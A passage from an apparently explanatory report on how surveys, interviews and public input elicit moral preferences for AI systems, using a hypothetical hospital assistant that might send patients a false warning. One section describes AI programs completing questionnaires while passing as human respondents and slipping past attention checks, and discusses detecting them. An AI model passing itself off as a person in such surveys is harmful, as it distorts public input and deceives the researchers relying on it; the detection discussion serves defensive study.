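*Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 AI conference paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Close calls were again less stable. This time the researchers estimated each person's weights only from questions that did not repeat, so they did not use the same answers both to measure stability and to estimate the weights used to explain it.

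They also trained a separate model of each person for each session. Two models of the same person tended to agree less when more time had passed between the sessions, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random error would not grow with time, so some people's views had probably changed.

The researchers then compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were relatively stable. Models trained on a single person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a small language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was five points.

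Part of that gap is unavoidable. If someone gives an unusual answer 15% of the time at random, even a perfect model of their views will get 15% of their answers wrong. In three of four tests, though, the models of people with unstable answers made more errors as time passed after the training session. This is more worrying because the models had apparently learned views that people later abandoned.

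### Noise and drift

Suppose 60% of people in the hospital's district reject the false warning, and each answer has a 15% chance of coming out the wrong way. The survey would then find that

0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 57%

reject it. With a true share *p* and an error rate *e*, the result is

½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½)

so random error pulls every result towards 50–50 but never past it, as long as *e* is below one half. A hospital that knows *e* can undo the effect: (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.60. It pays for this in precision, and would need about twice as many respondents for the same margin of error.

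The weight of the deception survives this kind of error, just as it survived careless answers in the choice survey.

Inconsistent answers can reverse a majority when one side wavers more than the other. Suppose the 60% who reject the lie find it a close call and give an answer that contradicts their view 25% of the time, while the 40% who accept it are firm and do so only 5% of the time. The survey would find 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 47% against the lie. The overall error rate is 17%, within the range that Boerstler and colleagues report, so an average rate isn't enough to correct the result.

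Random error can also hide people who refuse on principle. If someone who would always reject the lie answers wrongly 15% of the time, there is only a 38% chance that they reject it in all six of six questions. (Firm views are probably more like the easy kidney pairs. With a 1% error rate, the chance is 94%.)

Noise affects models of individuals more than it affects group averages. Different people's errors largely cancel out in an average, but a model of one person relies mainly on that person's answers. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged about 14 crashes each, so at an error rate of 15%, about two of each visitor's answers would be wrong.

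Drift is a lasting change of view, so averaging repeated surveys doesn't remove it. Suppose 60% of people reject the false warning in spring, but only 45% do in autumn, after months of long waits. Averaging the two surveys gives 52.5%, a majority that no longer exists. Surveying more people would make that figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

The stability score doesn't distinguish noise from drift. Someone who accepts the lie in five sessions and rejects it in the next five scores 50%, the lowest possible score, but may now be quite sure that lying is wrong. The hospital could ask the same question twice in one session and again a month later to separate the two. Disagreement between answers within the session is mostly noise, and any extra disagreement after a month suggests drift.

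### Preferences made while answering

Correcting for noise makes sense only if each person has a true answer that the noise obscures. Many psychologists doubt this. They think people often construct a preference while they answer. Keswani and colleagues cite Paul Slovic, among others, for this idea.

This may explain the hospital's two weights, 20 and 30. The levy may have made people think of their household budget, and the choice between plans may have made them think of patients waiting for scans. If so, repeating the questions, however often, would not reveal a single correct weight.

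The kidney results fit this theory. When nearly everything favours one patient, people will choose that patient however they arrive at an answer, while in a close case their choice depends on what they notice first. However, someone who always gives each factor the same weight but makes random mistakes would also change their answer more often in close cases, so stability alone can't show which explanation is right.

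In the 2026 study, the people with the most stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way. In the first case a designer should trust the later answers, but in the second there would be reason to trust the earlier ones.

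### When people would rather not choose

Most of these surveys make people choose one option or the other. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about who should receive a kidney, and let one group answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

| | Chose the more popular patient | Chose the other patient | Flipped a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
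| Coin allowed (62 people) | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 83% | 17% | – |

Many undecided people had a leaning but didn't want it to determine who got the kidney. In the group forced to choose, 83% picked the more popular patient. If undecided people found the two patients equally good, as is commonly assumed, each would count as half a vote for either side, and the figure would have been 62 + 15 = 77%. Leaving them out would give 89%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both assumptions. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of those who chose the coin flip would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose.

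People may not decide because the options seem too similar, both are bad, both are so good that rejecting either feels wrong, or each is better in a different way. Some don't want to play god. The researchers turned several of these reasons into formulas. In the formula for similar options, preferring A has the score *u*(A) − *u*(B), preferring B has the score *u*(B) − *u*(A), and indecision has a fixed score *λ*. The logit formula turns the three scores into probabilities. If *λ* is 0.5 and the options are equally good, a person is undecided 45% of the time. If one option is better by 2, this falls to 18%.

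In a second experiment, no single formula fitted everyone. Among the 106 people who used the coin at least once, the formula for similar options fitted best for 29, and one for two strong claims fitted best for 22. A neural network fitted best for another 30, but it doesn't show why they were undecided.

The hospital would need to know the reason, because each reason requires a different response. If patients find overbooking and the false warning equally acceptable, the assistant can use either. If they find both unacceptable, the hospital should look for another measure, and if they think a human should decide, the assistant should ask one.

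### Should the car ignore who people are?

The Moral Machine, the website where visitors judge crashes, also made people choose. Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that forcing a choice had produced preferences for some kinds of people over others. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, asking about one feature at a time. Some participants had to say which group a self-driving car should save, while the rest could also answer that it should treat the lives of both groups equally.

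When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when that was an option. These results are compatible because a forced choice records which group people would rather save, even if almost all of them think a self-driving car should ignore gender.

The Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered the criticism in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options in the new survey mentioned killing, for example "Kill children and save elderly people", while the third said only that the car should treat their lives equally. The third option could have said, just as accurately, that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

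Bigman and Gray had partly tested this. In a second study of 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment stayed high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues note that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

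They also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users. After judging 13 crashes, these users had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. They still clearly favoured the young. They put gender and fitness at the midpoint more often than anywhere else, but those preferences had been weak in the original results too. The sliders and the crashes clearly differed only on social status, where people tended to spare high-status characters in the crashes but wanted equal treatment on the sliders.

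The two sides still disagree about age, since about 80% of the participants in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted people of different ages treated equally. The sliders are not a neutral test, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and users had just made 13 forced choices. Awad and colleagues found much the same pattern among users who had moved a given slider, but those users may still have left it near where it started.

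Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may draw out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified", which would fit the theory of constructed preferences. On social status, though, results from both methods suggest that the public doesn't want cars designed to follow the forced choices.

The hospital can check its wording by giving each random half of the sample a different version of the question. One half might read that a ban on false warnings means "the hospital tells every patient the truth", and the other half might read that it means "30 more patients per 1,000 will miss timely treatment". If a majority supports the ban in one half and opposes it in the other, the hospital hasn't found a public view that the assistant could follow.

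### What a click leaves out

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and asked for the reasoning behind each choice. All participants considered two of the hard pairs from the 2024 study. They split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

People often attached different meanings to the same feature. Some saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and some as a place in a queue that should be respected out of fairness. They could treat past drinking as a sign of how well a patient would look after the new kidney, or as something to hold against the patient. A survey that records only the choice gives all these people a weight for "years waiting" or "drinks per day" without recording why they chose as they did. That weight may mislead in a new case, such as a patient who has waited for years but is in no immediate danger.

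The importance of one feature could also depend on another, in ways that sixty more choices between patients wouldn't explain. Some participants counted dependants only if they were young. Others counted one child the same as two, because they didn't want to weigh one child's loss of a parent against two children's. One person gave waiting time more weight in one pair because the patients were otherwise more alike.

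Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while talking. One had said a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then decided that it indicated something about quality of life. Six were unsure of some of their judgements, and several participants wanted more information about the patients. One of them made a choice and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A pairwise survey would have recorded that choice the same way as an easy one.

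Asking people for their reasons in an interview may change what they think, and they may give reasons that sound better than their real ones. But a hospital could use a few dozen interviews to find out which features and exceptions a larger survey needs to include.

### Asking again and asking why

Repeating questions reduces random error. If someone answers wrongly 15% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of five less than 3%. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more reliable than they are, so the kidney researchers shuffled the order.

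But it is hard to get people to come back. Only 29 of the 82 people in the second kidney study answered all 600 questions, and in the 2026 study 132 of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions. Those who stay may be unusually patient or interested. Boerstler and colleagues think asking once is enough when answers are clear or 80–90% stability is acceptable, but not for questions as serious as who gets a kidney. The hospital could ask everyone once, then invite a few hundred of them, chosen at random, to answer the questions near the break-even point again.

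The questionnaire should also let people answer that they can't decide, and should then ask them why. It should offer "the assistant should ignore this feature" as a separate answer, because that is a definite rule that a machine can follow.

Software could identify when people contradict themselves. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, propose a system that compares people's choices with their written reasons. They used a Dutch survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. If someone backs a policy associated with sustainability but writes only about saving money, the system detects a conflict. It can then ask whether it misinterpreted the explanation, or let the person add reasons or change the choice.

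When people's choices and reasons conflicted, the researchers gave priority to the values in the reasons. This brought the system's estimates of people's values closer to those of human evaluators. But their method for deciding whom to question first did not clearly beat standard alternatives. They tested it on answers that people had already labelled, without going back to the participants, so the results don't show how citizens would react to follow-up questions.

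At the hospital, the system might notice a respondent who accepts the false warning but writes that patients deserve the truth. It should ask a neutral question, such as "Which of these is closer to your view?" A leading question, such as "Are you sure you want the hospital to lie?", would create some of the preferences the system was supposed to clarify.

### Programs that answer surveys

Online surveys face a newer problem, because an AI program can fill in a questionnaire. People might use one to earn the payment that online panels usually offer (the 2026 kidney study paid $12 an hour), or because they care about the result.

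*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 14 questions about which patient should get a kidney, all of which people had answered in earlier research, and repeated the set 60 times for each model. On simple questions about age or drinking, the models mostly agreed with people. But people chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6% of theirs, depending on the model. The models also rarely chose a coin flip when it was an option, and some differed sharply from people over how much a patient's dependants should count.

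Such answers would bias a survey in one direction, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the bias. Suppose 60% of the real respondents reject the false warning, but programs complete a fifth of the questionnaires and all accept it. The survey would then show only 0.8 × 60% = 48% rejecting the warning, even though most real respondents reject it.

The usual defences against programs that answer surveys don't look strong. Boerstler and colleagues checked attention by including a patient who would lose a decade of life from the transplant, but a program that can read the question will probably pass this check too. Filtering for reliability could make the problem worse, because a hospital might discard patients whose answers vary and keep programs that give the same answer every time.

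Perfect consistency on hard questions, or a complete lack of indecision, might therefore be a sign that a respondent is an AI program. The sign is weak, because some people are also consistent, and Dickerson and colleagues found that models expressed more indecision after training on a small set of human decisions. Written reasons may be more useful. The researchers cite work by Garcia and colleagues in which people could recognise AI-generated moral reasoning from its language. But telling known human answers from known AI answers is easier than catching a program built to pass as a person, and newer models may write more like people.

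The hospital can avoid part of the problem by choosing whom to survey. It could draw names from its patient register and the district's list of residents, and send each person a single-use code. This would stop one person from submitting many questionnaires, but not from having a program fill one out. For the few questions that determine whether the assistant may lie, in-person interviews like those researchers conducted after the Exxon Valdez spill may be worth the cost.

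## What have surveys told the developers of language models?

Chatbot developers already collect many human judgements, but mostly about particular answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, without having to say what they value. Developers use these choices to train a separate preference model that can score any answer, usually with the same logit formula that turned the hospital's choices into weights. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Developers face general questions about values when they write rules for the chatbot. Constitutional AI, a method developed by the company Anthropic, uses a grading model instead of a person to pick the answer that better fits a written principle. The list of principles is called a constitution, and someone has to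 decide what it includes.

### A constitution from the public

Anthropic's employees had compiled the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, and the company admitted that this gave developers an outsized role. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an attempt, run with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, to get the constitution's principles from the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) published a research paper on the project under the same title.

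About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The organisers wanted a sample that matched the country by age, gender, income and region. But they invited only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because participants in pilots without this screening had been confused and written off-topic statements. The sample therefore left out people who hadn't been following AI, although chatbots may affect them too.

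Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per statement. Polis identified two groups of people with different opinions, and the researchers kept a statement only if it passed a threshold of agreement within both groups, which protects the smaller group better than a simple majority vote would. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and one group has 80 people and the other 20. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one has 80% support overall, but it falls short of the threshold in the smaller group.

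The drawback is that the constitution leaves out whatever the two groups disagree about. The researchers dropped a statement that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another that it should do roughly the opposite. A model trained on this constitution therefore gets no direct guidance on that question, and its behaviour depends on the rest of its training.

The organisers also edited what people had written. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant, technically infeasible or about product features, among other reasons, which left 275. The researchers then merged similar statements. Three about racism and sexism became a single principle, for example. They did this partly to avoid giving repeated ideas extra weight, but they aren't sure it was the right choice, because keeping the duplicates might have represented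 majority opinion better. Finally, they reworded statements such as "The AI should not do X" as instructions for choosing between two answers.

About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

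To see what difference the public's constitution made, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. In a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Both models' answers to opinion polls were closer to those of liberal Americans than to those of conservatives.

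These small differences don't show that the public mostly agreed with Anthropic, because the training may not have taught the models the new principles. The researchers used the same prompts for both models and later thought this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. They also had no test of how closely each model followed its constitution.

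Anthropic and its partner made the final decisions throughout, including the choice of sample, threshold and wording. The public's constitution applied only to a test model, and Claude still used the one that employees had compiled.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. In February 2025, it reported running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

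OpenAI showed these people prompts for which the ideal answer was debatable, each with four possible answers. It had generated three of the answers to reflect different opinions and taken the fourth from its model GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the rules or vote on them.

OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

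The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also notes that the ranker had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. Participants may therefore have agreed with preferences the ranker had already learned as much as with the Model Spec. Running the same ranker without the document would show how much the rules contributed to the agreement.

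OpenAI then looked for changes to the rules that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, an AI model proposed changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the participants' preferences and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether people's written explanations supported the changes. The researcher could notice things the automated approach missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the explanations of a million people.

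OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as whether more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. Someone who ranks one persuasive political message highly may not have considered what happens if a chatbot writes millions of them, each for a different voter. The hospital's respondents had a similar problem when they judged a single false warning. OpenAI could have explained this risk to participants and asked them again, but it didn't check its final proposals with them.

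According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from different parts of the company approves the final version. The Spec contains hard rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that the higher a rule's authority, the less likely it was to adopt a change from the public. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, many of which a user could already change.

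OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate enough, but lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

### What people ask for in their own words

Participants in OpenAI's survey could respond only to prompts that OpenAI had picked. The PRISM dataset includes answers to a more open question. In late 2023, researchers asked 1,500 crowdworkers from 75 countries to imagine they were instructing an AI model how to behave, and to write two to five sentences about what it should and shouldn't do.

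Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter.

People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to cite sources, some wanted it to rely on experts, and some wanted it to include unpopular views. These requests conflict whenever a well-known view is unpopular with experts. The statement "The AI should be truthful" would probably pass a public vote in every opinion group, but developers would still have to decide what the AI should say when the requests conflict.

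People disagreed about other features. Some wanted the AI to behave like a human, and others objected. Some wanted strict safety restrictions, while others saw restrictions as censorship. Many also distinguished between what the AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Written rules can express this distinction, as those in the Model Spec do, but people can't express it by choosing between two answers.

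People outside the 49% may also care about truth, because the average answer was only 40 words long and people probably mentioned whatever came to mind first. When PRISM asked directly how important it was for an AI to be factual and informative, the average rating was 89 out of 100. The percentages are also approximate, because deciding which value a sentence expresses takes judgement. Two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

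Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that chatbots still make things up despite clear demand for accuracy, and that this suggests current methods fail to identify what people want. But developers may know that people want accuracy and be unable to provide it, in which case the problem is implementing the value rather than identifying it.

### Principles drawn from reasons

Reducing a thousand wishes by hand to a list short enough for a constitution takes a lot of editing. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Beyond Preferences*. They also used people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer over another, since a choice can have several explanations.

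In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely say that the chatbot doesn't understand, and a person chose the longer one. An AI model given only this choice might infer that people want more detail, but the person found the shorter answer dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

The method has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or wish as one or more general principles.
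2. Software converts each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups principles with similar numbers.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. Software scores the summaries and keeps the best.

Bell and colleagues took the reasons from a dataset of rated answers called HelpSteer2 and the wishes from PRISM. The reasons were mostly about whether an answer was direct and correct, while concerns about safety, fairness and tone came up much more often in the wishes. This makes sense because people rarely see a modern chatbot do something dangerous, so they rarely have cause to give danger as a reason for rejecting an answer. A developer who relies only on ratings could miss what people most want to prevent. The hospital would have the same problem if it asked patients to rate only the messages they had received and none of those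 messages was a lie.

In step 4, the software scores each principle drawn from the reasons by how well it predicts people's choices, and each principle drawn from the wishes by how close it is to the other wishes. Bell and colleagues describe closeness as a rough substitute for consensus. It may be very rough, because "The AI should have strict safety rules" and "The AI should not have strict safety rules" could get similar numbers even though the people who wrote them disagree. A public vote on the resulting list would be one way to catch this.

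In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use. The earlier method used neither the reasons nor the wishes, so this comparison can't show which helped more. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally on standard tests, although the one trained on the new constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

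### What people say matters and what they reward

Researchers can also use PRISM to check people's stated priorities against their ratings. Participants first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's answers. They then held several conversations with chatbots. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings, which 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models.

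They needed some way to measure how much of each quality an answer had. Their first approach was to have software look for signs of it in the text:

| Quality | Average importance (0–100) | What the software measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 90 | Similarity to the user's message |
| Factual and informative | 89 | Numbers and capitalised words |
| Well written | 87 | Few defects, such as repetition |
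| Safe | 81 | Phrases expressing caution |
| Covers several viewpoints | 76 | Phrases that introduce viewpoints |
| Creative | 70 | Variety of words |
| Reflects my values | 54 | Similarity to the user's description of themselves |

(People put the least importance on an AI reflecting their own values or culture, though they differed a lot on this.)

On these measures, people's stated priorities barely predicted how much each quality counted in their ratings. If someone ranked a quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities, the text measure of that quality counted for only 0.08 rating points more on average, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

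Chen and colleagues then used other participants' perceptions instead. After each conversation, people had said how factual, safe, creative and so on their favourite answer was. The researchers averaged these judgements for each model and checked whether people who cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others had found strong on it. They did, and the corresponding figure was 0.93 points. When the researchers paired each priority with a different quality, the average figure was close to zero, so the result wasn't simply because people who cared about quality in general preferred models that were good overall.

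Poor text measures are the obvious explanation, since answers full of cautious phrases didn't strike people as particularly safe, and numbers and capitalised words did little to make an answer seem more factual. Averaging many people's perceptions also removes a lot of random error, which could account for part of the improvement. Models that people found strong on one quality also tended to be strong on the others (the average correlation was 0.92), so the data provide limited information for telling the qualities apart.

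Length affected ratings more than any of the text measures of the qualities in the survey, though nobody had been asked about length. With the other features held constant, an answer that was one standard deviation longer got 5.6 more points. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.9 points, and the language of refusals lowered them by 2.1. A developer who trains a chatbot on such ratings will therefore tend to get longer answers with more lists, whatever people say they value. Longer answers also tended to seem more factual and to cover more viewpoints, so some people may have rated them higher because they took length as a sign of something they valued.

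The researchers learned more about length from people's specific requests than from their general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers looked only at earlier requests. Their software found only about a fifth of such requests, so a direct question about length might work better still.

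Finally, Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a person helps predict which answers they will prefer. They started with a model that treated everyone alike, which correctly predicted the preferred answer in 65.8% of pairs.

| What the researchers added or changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, with the text measures | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, with others' perceptions | +0.02 |
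| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's written requests in other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| A better statistical method, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The gain was clearly above zero only for the written requests, and the researchers didn't adjust for having tried twelve sources of information.

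Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much weight people gave to length and some other features, but half of the participants had no more than six conversations, too few to measure one person's weights. When the researchers split each person's conversations at random and estimated the weights from each half, the two estimates were almost unrelated (the average correlation was 0.02). The correlations were about as low in simulations in which people really did differ by the estimated amounts, so the low correlation doesn't show that everyone wants the same thing.

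Two other projects that Chen and colleagues cite got similar results. PRISM-X recruited 530 of the original participants again two years later and found that training a model on one person's data gave it only a marginal advantage over training on everyone's. In LiteraryTaste, 60 readers each chose between 100 pairs of creative texts, and their stated reading preferences were of limited use for modelling those choices. LiteraryTaste had far more data per person than PRISM, so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the weak link between people's stated preferences and their choices.

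These results are less discouraging for a public constitution, which needs only average answers, than for a personal chatbot. The models tested were from late 2023 and had to keep their answers short. The ratings also show which answers people liked, so even in the many conversations about values or controversial topics, a high rating doesn't mean that the participant thought the answer was morally right.

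### Telling an AI agent or showing it

A person who delegates decisions to an AI agent has to convey their preferences to it. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight may end up with a very long layover because they forgot to rule it out. Ellis and Huang tested whether written instructions or examples of a person's choices work better.

Researchers had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing. One agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, was given only the choices, and another was given only the instructions. Participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many each agent had predicted correctly. Bonus payments depended partly on the agents' decisions, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

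The agent given the choices got 74% right and the agent given the instructions got 71%. The difference was less than half a question out of 13, but it was statistically significant. Two example choices were enough to match the written instructions. The new lotteries resembled the old ones, which probably helped the agent that had seen the old choices.

Most of the gap seems to come from people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. When an AI model wrote the instructions instead, the agent that followed them did about as well as the one given examples of participants' choices. Examples worked better for about half of the participants, instructions for a quarter, and the two were equally good for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two agents, they chose the one that was more accurate for them no more often than chance.

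None of these tasks was a moral one, because participants chose between sums of money for themselves and nobody else gained or lost. Attitudes to risk are hard to describe, but some moral rules are easy to state and hard to show by example. A hospital manager can write "Never lie to a patient" in a few seconds, whereas an agent that saw only 13 of the manager's past choices between plain reminders and announced overbooking would have no evidence about lying. But a manager who has to balance waiting times against overcrowding might well find it easier to give examples.

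The hospital could give its agent both written instructions and choices, but these sometimes conflict. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and got similar overall results, except that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions when they conflicted with the choices.

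## Should an AI system follow what people say, what they do, or what they would say after reflection?

Suppose the manager of the hospital's appointments desk instructs the assistant never to lie to a patient, but she has often told people in the waiting room that the doctor was "just finishing" when the doctor hadn't arrived yet. An assistant that learns from both her instructions and her conduct has to decide which to follow. For music, her past choices might well be a better guide than what she says, since people often can't describe their tastes. But her lies don't show that lying to patients is right, or even that she thinks it is. She may have been tired or embarrassed, and might be horrified to find a machine copying her.

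### What behaviour can show

The main argument for following behaviour is that someone who makes a real decision has to live with it, and usually knows more about the situation than someone who only imagines it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) cites survey data in which fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive that diagnosis do. The paper concludes that survey answers that clearly conflict with what people do are only a limited basis for policy.

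This example supports them less than it seems to. Women who would continue the pregnancy whatever the result have less reason to take the test, so those who receive a diagnosis may already have held different views before the test. The figures also concern what women choose for themselves, which doesn't settle what a hospital should recommend.

People also act against their values out of weakness, or because they have little choice. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that circumstances may limit what people can do, and that people may be giving up one value for another. A patient who keeps going to a hospital that misleads her may have no other hospital nearby. If she has never known a better one, she may even have stopped minding.

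An AI system that learns from what people do will copy bad behavior as well as good. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had picked well-behaved pedestrians, and they needed a moral standard of their own to pick them.

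There is a technical problem as well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss the formula that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from behaviour:

P(*c*) ∝ e^(*β* · *U*(*c*))

*U*(*c*) is the expected value of option *c* to the person, and *β* is how reliably that person picks the better option. With *β* set to 1, this is the logit formula from the hospital's choice survey. Changing the sign of both *β* and *U* leaves every probability the same, because (−*β*) × (−*U*) = *β* × *U*. The manager's record therefore fits someone who wants patients to suffer and usually fails to act on it just as well as someone who wants them to feel at ease and usually succeeds.

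Nobody would believe the second explanation, but the record alone can't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that even preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. In practice, the problem matters more when both explanations are plausible. The manager may value comfort over honesty, or she may value honesty more but give in when a patient looks upset, and the easiest way to find out is to ask her.

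### A car for other people

The best-known conflict between moral judgement and self-interest in this field comes from six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked them about self-driving cars that could save pedestrians by sacrificing their own passengers. (All figures except the first are medians on a scale up to 100.)

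| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% yes |
| What is the most moral program, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimise casualties)? | 85 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that would sacrifice you and a relative to minimise casualties? | 19 |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers? | 50 |
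| How likely are you to buy a self-driving car if the government requires it to minimise casualties? | 21 |
| How likely are you to buy one without such a rule? | 59 |

Approval depended on how many lives would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian. In another of the surveys, people divided 100 points between programs. The program that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 as a program to buy.

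The two answers conflict, but both were stated preferences, since nobody bought a car. One answered a moral question and the other a personal one, and respondents could be sincere about both. Designers therefore have to decide which answer the car's rule should follow, and they can't settle this by trusting actions over words. Purchases are a poor basis for the rule, because pedestrians have no say in which car the driver buys.

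Real conduct might differ from both answers. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports a virtual driving study in which participants, who were in no real danger, made choices consistent with the aim of saving more lives, even when they had to sacrifice themselves in the simulation.

The answers about buying still matter as a forecast of demand. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if everyone used them, and a rule that they must minimise casualties would prevent another 10. If the rule put off more than about 1% of buyers, more people would die than without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could have this kind of effect, although they add that public opinion was at a very early stage and could change. To avoid those extra deaths, a government could accept cars that protect their passengers without thinking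 that such cars do the right thing in a crash.

### Taking people at their word

If people's moral judgements are a better guide than their purchases, an AI system could follow what most people say is right. This would give its rules some legitimacy. Savulescu and colleagues argue that in a democracy, a policy's agreement with public preferences counts in its favour, though not decisively. They also think a moral judgement deserves some trust if people in many cultures share it and no known bias explains it.

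A majority vote is public consent only in a loose sense, though supporters sometimes say that the public has consented. A patient who voted against the false warnings hasn't agreed to receive one, and the majority can't agree on her behalf. The vote can at most give the hospital authority to act despite her objection, as an election gives a government authority to tax people who voted against it.

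The main objection to following stated judgements is that people can be prejudiced or ignorant. Savulescu and colleagues cite studies of similar dilemmas in which many people put compatriots ahead of foreigners, and some discriminated by race, class or disability. They also point out that almost everyone once held views about women and heretics that we now consider deeply wrong. As for ignorance, people who accept the hospital's false warning may not have realised that patients who discover the lie could stop believing its true messages.

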